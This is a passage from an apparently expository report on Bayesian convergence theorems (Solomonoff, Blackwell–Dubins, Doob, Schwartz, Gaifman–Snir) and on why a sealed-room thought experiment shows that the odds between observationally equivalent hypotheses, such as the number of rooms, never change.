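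2 Σ E[eₜ²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2, and so Σ E[eₜ²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ)

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the bound covers the entire infinite stream. Vitányi and Li state the bound with this constant in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*. Rathmanner and Hutter's version lacks the factor of 1/2 because they add the squared errors for 0 and for 1, which are equal when there are only two symbols. They also allow for a small additive constant. Solomonoff took 14 years to get from the prior to the first result of this type, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

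If K(μ) is 100 bits, the expected total of the squared errors is at most about 34.7. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of steps with such an error is at most about 3,470.

That figure is an average over the streams that μ could produce, and an unlucky stream could have more large errors. A general inequality in Hutter shows that, with 99 percent probability, a stream has at most about 347,000 large errors. A sharper inequality in the same work lowers the bound to about 7,930, with a probability above 99.3 percent.

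The bound also doesn't specify when the errors will occur. Suppose the stream consists entirely of ones. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones, M's probability that the next bit is 0 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number n. This probability does not fall steadily, because some large numbers have short programs. It is higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though tiny in both cases.

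For a coin with a bias of 0.65, Ada's expected squared error on toss n eventually shrinks roughly as 0.23/n, so her expected total grows without limit. For smooth priors over a continuum of parameters, Hutter gives a bound on relative entropy that grows with the logarithm of n. Ada's total grows very slowly, however, and is about 5.2 after a million tosses. About 2.8 of this comes from her prior, which makes her expect far too few heads at first, and about 2.4 comes from chance variation in the tosses. The part due to chance grows by about 0.5 with each further factor of ten, so the total would take more than 10^60 tosses to reach 34.7, the bound that Solomonoff's theorem gives for a process of 100 bits. Over any realistic number of tosses, a prior designed for coins therefore has less total error than that bound. The advantage of M is that it works without anyone knowing in advance that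 the stream comes from a coin.

### Merging with every computable measure

The error bound covers only the next bit. But M dominates μ, so μ is absolutely continuous with respect to M and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Leike concludes that M merges strongly with every computable measure.

For a coin with a bias of 0.65, M therefore succeeds where Ada's prior fails, because it gives that exact bias a positive weight. (A program can calculate with the number 0.65.)

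Merging also covers generalizations about the entire stream. In Leike's example, an observer records whether each object is a raven and whether it is black. If the process that generates the records is computable and never produces a non-black raven, M's probability that no such raven will ever appear tends to 1. Merging applies to every event in F∞, including this generalization, which no finite number of observations could prove.

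For a coin whose bias no program can compute, M does not merge strongly with the truth. Its forecasts of the near future still become accurate at almost all times, because some computable biases are arbitrarily close to the true one. Leike does not regard the failure to merge strongly as a defect peculiar to M, since no prior merges strongly with every possible coin.

All of these results assume that the prior includes the process behind the stream, and they don't show that the physical world is computable. No one can calculate K(μ) in general, because no algorithm finds the shortest program for every task, but any known program for μ gives an upper limit. If a 100-bit program calculates μ, then K(μ) is at most 100.

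### Prediction without discovery

Solomonoff's theorem is about an ideal reasoner's forecasts. It does not prove that the reasoner would discover the program that runs the world. Hutter states explicitly that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, and that identifying the true process is a different aim.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, make the distinction precise by asking what a reasoner is rewarded for. If the reasoner must name a program and the reward depends only on whether the program's next few bits are correct, two programs that print the same stream are equally good answers, and naming one is just a way of stating a forecast. If the reward depends on naming the exact program that generated the stream, the task is different and closer to finding an explanation.

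The two tasks differ in the case of the sealed room where Ada and Ben watch the tosses. The world with one room and the world with ten give every sequence of tosses the same probability, so both correspond to a single measure μ. In the weighted average over measures, μ has one weight, which is not divided between one room and ten. Hutter says that in this framework measures, environments and models are "the same objects". Leike similarly treats a hypothesis as a set of observation sequences. "All ravens are black" can be expressed as such a set, but "there are ten rooms" cannot, because any sequence of tosses could occur with either number of rooms.

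Under this definition, M contains no credence, right or wrong, about the number of rooms. Some physicists and philosophers might welcome that. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (Sienicki 2024, revised 2026) describes a theory developed by Markus Müller in which a prior like M directly determines what an observer should expect to experience next. In the theory's simplest version, the number of physical copies of an observer does not by itself affect those expectations. Sienicki thinks the 2024 version of the paper overstated the theory's achievements, and stresses in the 2026 revision that this claim about copies is a prediction of one theory, not an established result about duplication. Even if the prediction is correct, it concerns what an observer should expect to see, so it does not supply a credence that there are ten rooms.

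The sum over programs can reflect more of these differences. One program could simulate a world with a single room and print the tosses shown on its screen. Another could simulate ten rooms and print the tosses from one of the screens. The two programs are different bit strings, so each adds its own term to the sum.

Suppose the one-room program is 100 bits long, the ten-room program is 112 bits long, and both use the random bits after them on the tape to decide the tosses in the same way. Before the first toss, their weights are 2^(−100) and 2^(−112), so the odds of ten rooms to one are 1 to 4,096. If the coin is fair, one in 1,024 of the possible continuations of the tape leads to any particular run of ten tosses. Seeing ten tosses therefore reduces the weights to 2^(−110) and 2^(−122), and the odds are still 1 to 4,096. A million more tosses would also reduce both weights by the same factor,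 leaving the odds unchanged.

A reasoner who considered only these two programs would give the ten-room world a credence of about 0.00024 forever. If the reasoner considers many other programs too, the total weight of ten-room worlds can change as some programs make bad predictions. But the odds between two programs that generate the same stream never change. Sunehag and Hutter hold that consistency over time requires a reasoner to keep the same relative confidence in alternatives that the data have not contradicted.

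The figure of 12 bits depends on the choice of universal machine. On a machine with a built-in instruction for repeating part of a simulation, the ten-room program might be only 2 bits longer. The odds would then be 1 to 4, a credence of 0.2, and they would also never change.

Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this kind of dependence with a closed box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code might use its first bit to separate fruit from vegetables and a second bit to separate apples from oranges. Treating both values of each bit as equally likely then gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. A code with one symbol for each object gives all three a probability of 1/3. Opening the box settles which object is inside, so the choice of code hardly matters in the end, but Ada and Ben have no way to look outside their room.

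### Does the choice of machine wash out?

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior have a standard answer to the worry that it depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose U and V are universal machines with priors M_U and M_V. An interpreter of b bits lets U run any program written for V, so M_U(x) is at least 2^(−b) times M_V(x). Another interpreter gives a similar bound in the other direction, so the two priors dominate each other. They are therefore mutually absolutely continuous, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that their forecasts merge. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the convergence reply.

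The reply concerns the long run, and how long that may be depends on the length of the interpreter. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, a measure with a complexity of 100 bits on one machine may have a complexity of up to 1,100 bits on the other, which raises the bound on the total squared error from about 34.7 to about 381. For any finite run of zeros, some universal machines make the next bit more likely to be a one. Neth compares these machines to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and otherwise blue. In a language with "grue" as a basic word, it is simple to say that emeralds will stop being green.

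A second worry is that no program can calculate M, so nobody can use it. The standard answer is to approximate M, for instance by searching for short programs for a limited time. Neth argues that this undermines the answer to the first worry. Any usable approximation must be a computable prior, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

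Putnam's proof constructs the sequence one bit at a time. The first bit is 0, and each later bit is one to which the prior assigns a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits before it. The prior is computable, so the sequence is too. But the prior assigns a probability of at most 2^(−n) to the first n + 1 bits, so it assigns probability zero to the whole sequence.

Different approximations can exclude different sequences, and then they need not merge. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another divides their credence equally between a fair coin and an endless sequence of zeros. Both priors are computable. If zeros keep coming, the second person's credence in endless zeros passes 0.999 after ten of them, while the first person's forecast for the next bit stays at 1/2. The second person should give a probability of 1/2 to complete and permanent disagreement, by Nielsen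 and Stewart's consensus-or-polarization law.

Neth's dilemma is that convergence is guaranteed only for the exact priors, which nobody can use, and not for their approximations. One could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, but all of them would then exclude some of the same computable sequences. They would share an assumption about which patterns can occur, even though the prior was meant to detect every computable pattern.

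One objection is that an approximation is only a tool for estimating one's probabilities, so a person's actual prior could still be M, which does converge. Neth replies that any physical reasoner can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is doubtful that anyone could have M as their prior. This reply depends on what it takes to have a prior, which Neth does not try to settle. In any case, the dilemma shows only that approximations may fail to merge. Two approximations that agree about which events are impossible will merge, and people who work on the same problem may well choose such approximations. Their agreement then depends partly on a shared assumption. That is a problem for anyone who wanted a universal prior, but not for subjective Bayesians, who already expected it.

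If the dilemma had a solution, and Ada and Ben could both use exact Solomonoff priors based on different machines, they would be certain that their forecasts of the tosses would merge. Changing the machine raises the limit on total forecast error by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when spread over an endless stream of tosses. But it also multiplies the odds between the two room programs by a fixed factor, which no toss ever reduces.

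Two people can agree about the tosses from the start and still disagree about the rooms. Suppose Ben's machine is the same as Ada's, but with the two room programs swapped. The 100-bit string that makes Ada's machine simulate one room makes Ben's simulate ten, and the 112-bit string does the reverse. Every input still produces the same output on both machines, so M(x) is the same for every string x, and Ada and Ben make identical forecasts before the first toss and after every toss. Yet for this pair of programs, Ada's odds are 4,096 to 1 in favor of one room, and Ben's are 4,096 to 1 in favor of ten.

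## Posterior consistency and the requirement that data identify the hypothesis

If Ada and Ben agree about every toss but disagree about the rooms, a theorem about forecasts does not show that their disagreement will shrink. Other statistical theorems give conditions for posterior consistency, which means that a person's credence concentrates on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. For a coin, this means that the credence that the bias lies within any margin of the true bias, however narrow, tends to 1.

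### Doob's theorem

Joseph Doob proved the first general result of this kind in 1949 but only outlined the argument. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives the full proof.

Let θ be an unknown feature of the world, such as a coin's bias, and let a person have a prior over its possible values. Each value determines a probability distribution P_θ for one observation, and the observations are independent draws from that distribution. Apart from technical conditions, Doob needs only identifiability, which here means that different values of θ give different distributions P_θ. The theorem is then:

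If the true parameter value lies in a certain set of prior probability one, the posterior concentrates on that value with probability one.

The proof starts with the martingale argument from step 3 of the Blackwell–Dubins proof. The argument concerns a quantity g(θ) that depends on the parameter, such as one that equals 1 if the bias is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The person's successive estimates of g(θ) converge to the estimate they would make after seeing the whole stream, whether or not θ is identifiable.

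Identifiability determines whether θ can be recovered from the whole stream of observations. By the law of large numbers, the share of observations that fall in a set A tends to P_θ(A), and these limits for a suitable countable collection of sets determine the entire distribution. If only one value of θ produces that distribution, θ can be recovered, and the person's final estimate of g(θ) is correct. If two values produce it, the stream only narrows θ to those two, and the final estimate is an average over both. Miller completes the proof by applying the result to a countable collection of small regions around the possible values. Most of the proof is spent showing that the rule for recovering θ from the stream is measurable, so that its expected values are defined.

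Some statements of the theorem don't mention identifiability. Kleijn (2016), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states it for hypotheses that are themselves distributions of the data, so two hypotheses with the same distribution count as one and the condition holds automatically. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes parameters from distributions, so it must state the condition explicitly. In the sealed room, neither version implies that the tosses will reveal the number of rooms. If hypotheses are distributions over tosses, the theorem applies, but "there are ten rooms" is not one of the hypotheses. If a hypothesis specifies both a bias and a number of rooms, "there are ten rooms" is a claim about the parameter, but the parameter is not identifiable.

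The condition takes this simple form only because the observations are independent draws from a single distribution, so that repetition magnifies any difference between two hypotheses. In other settings, two hypotheses can give the data different probabilities and still leave an observer of the infinite stream unsure which is true. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) gives an example in which reading number m has mean β/m and variance 1. QuantEcon's measurements, with an expected mean of 0 or 2/m, are the cases β = 0 and β = 2. If a person's prior for β is normal with standard deviation 1, the readings become less informative so quickly that the posterior standard deviation never falls below about 0.61. Choi and Ramamoorthi show that consistency generally requires each parameter value, outside a set with prior probability zero, to give probability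 one to a set of streams that doesn't overlap with the set for any other remaining value.

Doob's theorem also allows exceptions with prior probability zero, and critics have objected that these can include almost every parameter value. Finn, who is certain that a coin's bias is 0.75, satisfies the theorem trivially, but his posterior is consistent only if the bias is 0.75. Miller replies that the exceptions are few when the prior is well chosen. Ada's prior has positive density at every bias between 0 and 1, so her exceptions form a set of total length zero. But Miller accepts that the theorem can't show whether a given value is an exception. It therefore doesn't rule out that Ada would fail to learn that a coin's bias is exactly 0.65.

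### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz proved a theorem in 1965 that does apply to particular values. When the data have finitely many possible outcomes, as with coins and dice, the posterior is consistent whenever the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth. With infinitely many outcomes, such a prior can still produce an inconsistent posterior, as David Freedman showed in 1963. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) describes the result: for any two hypotheses, some prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the first, yet leads a person to become certain of the second when the first is true.

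Schwartz uses a stricter measure of closeness, the Kullback–Leibler distance from the true distribution P₀ to a rival P. This is the relative entropy used in the proof of Solomonoff's bound, computed for a single observation. If the distance is δ, the likelihood ratio of P₀ to P after n observations grows roughly like e^(δn) in the long run.

Let U be a neighborhood of P₀. Schwartz's theorem has two conditions:

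- **Prior mass near the truth.** For every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of distributions within Kullback–Leibler distance δ of P₀.
- **Tests.** There is a sequence of statistical tests, one for each number of observations, whose probability of rejecting P₀ when it is true tends to 0. Their probability of accepting P₀ when the truth lies outside U also tends to 0, and does so uniformly over all the alternatives.

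If both hold, the posterior probability of U tends to 1 with P₀-probability one.

In their proof, Choi and Ramamoorthi write the posterior probability of the alternatives outside U as a fraction. The denominator adds up the likelihoods of all hypotheses relative to the truth, weighted by the prior, and the numerator does the same for the alternatives alone. Prior mass near the truth keeps the denominator from shrinking exponentially, and the existence of tests makes the numerator shrink exponentially, so the fraction tends to 0.

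Both conditions hold for Ada and Ben when the coin's bias is 0.65. The biases within a Kullback–Leibler distance of 0.005 run from about 0.60 to 0.70. Ada gives this range a prior probability of about 0.0006 and Ben gives it about 0.04, but any positive probability is enough, and both also give positive probability to the ranges for smaller distances. One can test a bias of 0.65 against biases outside the range from 0.60 to 0.70 by rejecting 0.65 if the share of heads is below 0.625 or above 0.675. After 10,000 tosses, each kind of error has a probability below 1 in 100,000. If the bias is 0.65, Ada will therefore learn this with probability one, although Doob's theorem did not settle whether she would and her forecasts of the whole future never merge with the true probabilities.

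Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives the example of data drawn from an interval of known width and unknown location. Any shift of the interval makes the Kullback–Leibler distance infinite, because some observations that were possible become impossible. No prior can then satisfy Schwartz's first condition, but the posterior is still consistent.

The need for tests is harder to avoid. Suppose a test uses the tosses to distinguish one room from ten, and it rejects one room with probability α when there is only one. The tosses have the same distribution when there are ten, so the test again rejects one room with probability α and wrongly accepts it with probability 1 − α. The two error probabilities sum to 1 after any number of tosses, so they can't both tend to 0.

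Kleijn considers two sets of hypotheses, each with positive prior probability, and proves that the posterior probability of the wrong set tends to 0, for almost every hypothesis in either set, if and only if some sequence of tests can tell the two sets apart. A better proof therefore could not extend consistency to the number of rooms.

The difficulty also arises in applied statistics. *Bayesian Deep Generative Models for Multiplex Networks with Multiscale Overlapping Clusters* (2024) applies Schwartz's theorem to a model of networks and notes that learning the distribution of the data is not enough to learn the model's parameters. Learning the parameters requires a separate argument that the distribution determines them.

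### The Gaifman–Snir theorem

Doob and Schwartz assume that each hypothesis is a point in a parameter space. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, instead let a hypothesis be any sentence of a formal language. The language contains arithmetic and some empirical predicates, such as H(n) for "toss n lands heads". A possible world, or model of the language, specifies which numbers each empirical predicate applies to, while the mathematics is the same in all worlds. The language can express complicated hypotheses, such as "from some point on, every prime-numbered toss lands heads".

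Evidence consists of a sequence of sentences whose truth values the observer learns one at a time. A sentence separates two worlds if it is true in one and false in the other. The sequence is separating if, for every two different worlds, some sentence in it separates them. Gaifman and Snir prove that if the evidence is separating, two things happen with probability one:

1. The observer's credence in each sentence of the language tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false.
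2. The opinions of two people whose priors are mutually absolutely continuous merge over all sentences at once.

The proof uses the fact that, in spaces of this kind, a countable family of events that separates all the points also generates all the events. Separation therefore guarantees that F∞ contains every event, a condition that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem also requires. The martingale argument then completes the proof.

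A case with just two worlds and an added predicate R(k), for "room k exists", shows what happens without separation. World u has one room and world v has ten. The tosses are the same in both, say heads on every even-numbered toss and tails on every odd-numbered one. Ada's prior gives each world a probability of 0.5. Her evidence consists of the truth values of H(0), H(1), H(2) and so on, which are the same in both worlds, so her credence in R(2) stays at 0.5. If the theorem applied, her credence would tend to 0 in u and to 1 in v. Ben's credence in R(2) starts at 0.1 and also stays there, so he and Ada remain 0.4 apart, although neither rules out a world that the other allows.

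This is not a counterexample to the theorem, because the toss sentences don't separate u from v. Learning whether R(2) is true would end the disagreement at once, but nobody in the sealed room can find out. Gaifman and Snir also prove a version for partial evidence, in which convergence and merging hold for any class of sentences whose truth values never differ between worlds the evidence fails to separate. Such a class can include everything Ada could say about the tosses alone, but not R(2).

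All the worlds in this framework contain the same objects, the natural numbers, so a predicate like R has to represent the difference between a world with ten rooms and a world with one. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) argues that this fixed domain has another drawback. Any prior of Gaifman and Snir's kind gives every truth of arithmetic probability one. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic can't define its own truths, so no arithmetical formula can define such a prior over the whole language, and no computer could calculate it. The reasoner for whom Gaifman and Snir's theorem guarantees success is therefore an idealization, as with Solomonoff's prior.

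The table compares the theorems. Each makes a different assumption that prevents it from applying to hypotheses that agree on the probability of every observation stream.

| Theorem | What converges | Main assumptions | Does it cover observationally equivalent hypotheses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell–Dubins (1962) | Two people's forecasts of the whole future, to each other | Absolute continuity | No. It covers only events in F∞ |
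| Solomonoff | Forecasts of the next bit, to the true probabilities | A computable process | No. They count as one process |
| Doob (1949) | The posterior, to the true parameter, except on a set with prior probability zero | Independent draws from one distribution; an identifiable parameter | No. They violate identifiability |
| Schwartz (1965) | The posterior, to the true distribution | Independent draws; prior mass near the truth; tests | No. No test can tell them apart |
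| Gaifman–Snir (1982) | Credence in each sentence, to its truth value | Evidence that separates the worlds | No. No evidence sentence separates them |

### Are Bayesians too sure of success?

The guarantees proved by Doob and by Gaifman and Snir hold with probability one according to the person's own prior. Gaifman and Snir call this an "inner justification" and point out that it doesn't justify the prior. A familiar complaint is that such theorems show only what Bayesians believe about their future opinions. *Essays on Learning and Induction* (Nielsen 2019) traces this complaint to the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman.

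Nielsen asks when the qualification "with probability one" can be dropped. A Bayesian's probabilities converge without exception if and only if the prior probabilities of the propositions the person learns never become arbitrarily small. Ada can't meet this condition, because even n tails in a row, the most probable sequence under her prior, has probability 8/(8 + n), which tends to zero as n grows.

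Belot makes a stronger objection. Suppose someone sees a stream of zeros and ones and wants to know whether the entire stream is periodic, meaning that it repeats some block of bits forever. The infinite stream would determine the answer, so the convergence theorems apply. The person gives half their credence to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates the stream and spreads the other half over a list of all the periodic streams, giving nine tenths of that half to the first, nine hundredths to the second, and so on.

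An adversary who chooses the bits can keep this person's credence in periodicity from ever settling by alternately pushing it above and below 1/2. To raise the credence, the adversary copies a periodic stream that is still possible. Each new bit halves the weight of the coin hypothesis and leaves the weight of that stream unchanged. To lower the credence, the adversary picks bits that contradict the most probable remaining periodic stream. Each such bit also halves the weight of the coin hypothesis, but it cuts the total weight of the periodic streams to a ninth or less.

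Belot proves that every open-minded prior has this weakness. A prior is open-minded about a question if, after any finite amount of data, some continuations would raise the person's credence to at least 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. For a question like periodicity, such a prior fails on typical data streams, in the topological sense that the streams on which it succeeds form a negligibly small set. Yet the person must give probability zero to failing. Open-minded methods that aren't Bayesian also fail on typical streams, but someone who uses one can admit that it might fail. Belot argues that a theory of rationality that forbids this admission requires a kind of arrogance.

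Elga replied in 2016 that the arrogance comes from countable additivity, which a Bayesian may reject. In a simple example, a device is certain to produce fair tosses up to some finite point and then only zeros, but the probability that it has switched by any particular toss is zero. Countable additivity rules this out, because it would make the total probability of a switch zero. Without countable additivity the example is coherent, and the device gives every finite run of bits the same probability as a fair coin does. Someone who divides their credence equally between the device and a fair coin will therefore stay at 1/2 forever, and knows in advance that they will not converge to the truth.

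*Deceptive Credences* (2021) shows that priors of the kind used in this reply can give positive probability to being deceived, that is, to approaching certainty in something false. It questions whether a person with such a prior should be called "modest".

Simon Huttegger has defended Bayesians in two other ways. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argues that most of the worry disappears if we interpret the theorems as results about a large but finite number of observations. Convergence with probability one implies that the person's own probability of being close to the truth gets as near to 1 as we like after enough observations. At any given stage, they can still admit a real chance of being badly wrong. This doesn't settle the worry for questions such as periodicity, where perhaps no finite amount of data comes close to giving an answer.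 For these questions, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) accepts that standard probability theory can't adequately express the worry that an answer may always be out of reach, and proposes a nonstandard theory of probability instead.

*Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* rejects Belot's topological standard for a typical stream, objecting that it demands extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. In a topologically typical stream, the share of ones keeps returning arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, which few people would expect of a coin. The paper proposes that modest people are those whose disagreements respond to shared evidence, as in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

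This objection weakens Belot's claim that failure is typical, but the adversary's strategy doesn't depend on any notion of typicality. Belot seems right that a countably additive prior must assign probability 1 to its own eventual success on such questions. Huttegger's finite reading makes this less serious, since people only have finitely many observations and can be as modest as they like about those.

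### Why identifiability is a separate problem

Belot's objection concerns questions that the infinite data stream would answer, such as whether the stream is periodic. Belot objects that a Bayesian must be certain of eventually reaching the right answer to such questions. Even the whole stream would not reveal the number of rooms, and Bayesians are not overconfident about learning it.

Belot's contrasting example is another coin, which favors either heads or tails by two to one and is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. Suppose a person gives the six combinations equal credence and thinks that the three denominations behave alike. The tosses will show which side the coin favors but leave the person's credence in each denomination at 1/3. The person can work this out before the first toss, and Belot accepts that Bayesians facing such a problem willingly admit they may not succeed.

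Solving either problem would not solve the other. Rejecting countable additivity lets a person doubt that they will ever find out whether a stream is periodic, but it gives them no evidence about the number of rooms. A prior that converged to the truth about every event in F∞ on every stream would answer Belot's objection, but it would still not let a person learn how many rooms there are. Ada is already humble about this, since her credence in ten rooms is 0.5 and she is certain that it will be 0.5 after every toss.

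## Why the odds between copy counts never move

Ada can know before the first toss that her credence in ten rooms will never change. This follows from a short argument with three premises:

1. Equal likelihoods: one room and ten rooms give every possible observation stream the same probability.
2. Conditioning: credences change only by conditioning on evidence.
3. No outside evidence: all of Ada's evidence comes through the stream.

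If these are true, her odds of ten rooms versus one room stay the same after any number of tosses and in the limit.

In the sealed room, the likelihoods are equal by stipulation, and both worlds are certain to contain an Ada who watches the tosses. In *Are We Typical?*, the physicists Hartle and Srednicki (2007) defend a general principle of this kind for cosmology, that our data can't distinguish between two theories that predict them with equal probability. They apply it to theories on which our data are certain to occur at least once, however many exact copies of the data each theory contains.

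Dorr and Arntzenius use a version of conditioning that also covers memory loss. On this version, a rational person's credences at any time are their priors conditional on all the evidence they have at that time. If Ada forgot every toss, her forecast of heads would go back to 1/9, but her credence in ten rooms would still be 0.5.

The conclusion about any finite number of tosses comes straight from Bayes' rule. Let x be the tosses so far:

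P(N = 10 | x) / P(N = 1 | x) = [P(N = 10) / P(N = 1)] × [P(x | N = 10) / P(x | N = 1)]

Because the likelihoods are equal, the last factor is 1 for every x. Suppose the first three tosses all land heads. Ada gave this a probability of 1/165 and Ben gave it 8/11. Her forecast of heads on the next toss rises from 1/9 to 1/3, while his rises only from 0.89 to 0.92. But each of them gave the three heads the same probability whether there was one room or ten, so her odds between the two numbers stay at 1:1 and his stay at 1:9.

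"Prior" here means Ada's opinion just before the first toss, however she arrived at it. Dorr and Arntzenius prove a more general identity. If two hypotheses, given part of the evidence, make the rest equally probable, then their odds given all the evidence equal their odds given that part alone. In the sealed room, that part could be that Ada exists and is watching a screen. Some philosophers think this fact already favors ten rooms and others think it doesn't, but either way the tosses don't change the odds any further.

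### The whole infinite stream

Bayes' rule in this form can't be applied to the complete stream, because its probability is usually zero. This leaves a gap in the argument, since some questions can be answered from the complete stream but not from any finite number of tosses, and the number of rooms may be one of them.

Lévy's zero–one law, a consequence of the upward theorem used in the merging proof, closes the gap. For any event A, with probability one,

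P(A | Fₙ) → P(A | F∞)

If A belongs to F∞, the limit is 1 where A is true and 0 where it is false, which gives the law its name. "There are ten rooms" does not belong to F∞, so we have to work out its limit. P(A | F∞) is the function of the stream whose expected value, counting only streams in B, equals P(A and B) for every event B in F∞. Ada regards the number of rooms as independent of the stream, so for every such B

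P(N = 10 and B) = 0.5 × P(B)

The constant 0.5 therefore has the required expected values, so P(N = 10 | F∞) = 0.5. Even if Ada could see all the tosses, she would be no closer to knowing whether N = 10 than she was at the start.

This derivation uses countable additivity to extend the result from finite runs of tosses to all of F∞. Without countable additivity, the odds would still stay the same after any finite number of tosses, which is all anyone ever sees.

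### Agreement about tosses, disagreement about rooms

The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a theorem by Kartik, Lee and Suen about how two people, such as Ada and Ben, expect each other's opinions to change. Under certain conditions on the priors and the evidence, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate closer, on average, to their own current estimate.

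Ada and Ben's opinions about the coin follow this pattern. Ada expects about 11 heads in the first 100 tosses, so she expects Ben's forecast to fall from 0.89 to about 0.18. Ben expects about 89 heads, so he expects Ada's forecast to rise from 0.11 to about 0.82. Each expects the other's forecast to move toward their own, and at most one of them can be right. Neither expects the other's opinion about the rooms to change. Ada expects Ben's credence in ten rooms to still be 0.1 after 100 tosses, Ben expects hers to still be 0.5, and both are right.

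We can measure the two disagreements together with the total variation distance between Ada's and Ben's joint distributions over the future tosses and the number of rooms, N. This distance can't fall below 0.4, because their probabilities for N = 10 differ by 0.4.

It also can't stay far above 0.4. Two people whose opinions are a distance d apart have a portion 1 − d of their credence in common. For the future tosses, this portion is 1 − dₙ. For the number of rooms it is 0.6, made up of the 0.1 that both give to ten rooms and the 0.5 that both give to one. Since both treat the tosses and the rooms as independent, they have at least 0.6 × (1 − dₙ) in common about the pair. This gives

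0.4 ≤ joint distance ≤ 0.4 + 0.6dₙ

The joint distance is also at least dₙ, because it covers every event about the tosses. The table applies these bounds to the average distances that QuantEcon calculated for a coin with a bias of 0.65.

| Tosses seen | Average distance about future tosses | Average joint distance lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.992 | 0.992 and 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.519 | 0.519 and 0.711 |
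| 1,000 | 0.183 | 0.400 and 0.510 |
| 10,000 | 0.058 | 0.400 and 0.435 |

As dₙ tends to 0, the joint distance tends to 0.4. The disagreement that remains in the limit is all about the rooms, even if almost all of the initial disagreement was about the coin.

### The step of the merging proof that fails

Ada's and Ben's priors are mutually absolutely continuous even on the larger space that includes the number of rooms, so the theorem's main condition holds.

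As in the dispute about the mint, the proof fails at step 3. Zₙ, the likelihood ratio for the tosses so far, should converge to Z, the ratio for complete worlds, but Lévy's theorem gives only

Zₙ → E_P[Z | F∞]

This limit is no longer Z, because "there are ten rooms" is not an event in F∞.

Let Q be Ada's prior and P be Ben's, and suppose the share of heads tends to 0.65. The tosses contribute a factor of about 1/76 to Z. Z also depends on the number of rooms, which contributes a factor of 0.5/0.1 = 5 if there are ten and 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 if there is one. Z is therefore about 0.066 in a ten-room world and 0.0073 in a one-room world. But Zₙ is the same in both and tends to about 0.013, Ben's average of the two values given the whole stream. This average equals the factor from the tosses because Ben's average of the room factors is (0.1 × 5) + (0.9 × 5/9) = 1.

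Step 4 still holds, and it gives the distance as half of Ben's expected error about Z, as a proportion of his estimate. His error is 4 times the estimate if there are ten rooms and 4/9 of it if there is one, so the distance tends to

½ × [(0.1 × 4) + (0.9 × 4/9)] = 0.4

Step 6 was supposed to show that this error disappears, but it wrongly assumes that Ben's estimates of a truncated version of Z converge to the true value. They too converge only to an average over the number of rooms. In general, the joint distance tends to the distance that would remain between two people who had both seen the entire stream.

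The theorem still holds as a result about tosses. For events in F∞, the correct likelihood ratio is E_P[Z | F∞], and every step of the proof remains valid when it replaces Z.

### Unidentified parameters in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians call a quantity like the number of rooms an unidentified parameter, and they have argued for decades about how Bayesians should treat such parameters. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". His view is understandable because a person whose prior credences add up to 1 always has a posterior, whether or not the data can settle the question. According to San Martín's *Identifiability of structural characteristics* (2018), most Bayesian statisticians have sided with Lindley, though the role of identification remains open to debate.

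Joseph Kadane argued in the mid-1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood function, so it is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, explains that a Bayesian can always analyze a nonidentified model with a proper prior, but some quantities will have identical prior and posterior distributions.

In an example from San Martín and González (2010), *Bayesian identifiability*, an experiment has two outcomes. Hypothesis A gives the first outcome a probability of 1/2, while B and C both give it 1/3. For illustration, this report adds prior credences of 0.4 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.1 in C. If the first outcome occurs, the credences in B and C fall to 0.417 and 0.083. If the second occurs, they rise to 0.556 and 0.111. Either way, B remains exactly five times as probable as C. The data change the total credence in B and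 C, but the prior alone determines how that total is divided between them.

San Martín and González conclude that it isn't worth calculating separate posteriors for B and C, and recommend a model that treats them as a single hypothesis. That is good advice for forecasting, where the difference between B and C has no effect, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether B is true.

People often want to know what share of patients have a disease. In another example from San Martín and González, a diagnostic test comes back positive for 20 percent of patients, and no better test is available to check it. Perhaps the test is right 90 percent of the time for both sick and healthy patients, and 12.5 percent of the patients are sick. Or perhaps it never gives a false positive but misses one sick patient in five, and 25 percent are sick. Both possibilities predict 20 percent positives, so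 more results from the same test can't help us tell which is true. A Bayesian analysis will still produce a posterior for the share of sick patients, and San Martín and González warn that readers may mistake this for something learned from the data.

The general rule is simple to derive. Let c(p) be a person's prior credence in ten rooms on the assumption that the coin's bias is p. Once they know the bias, the tosses provide no further evidence about the rooms, so seeing the tosses x leaves that conditional credence alone:

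P(N = 10 | bias = p, x) = c(p)

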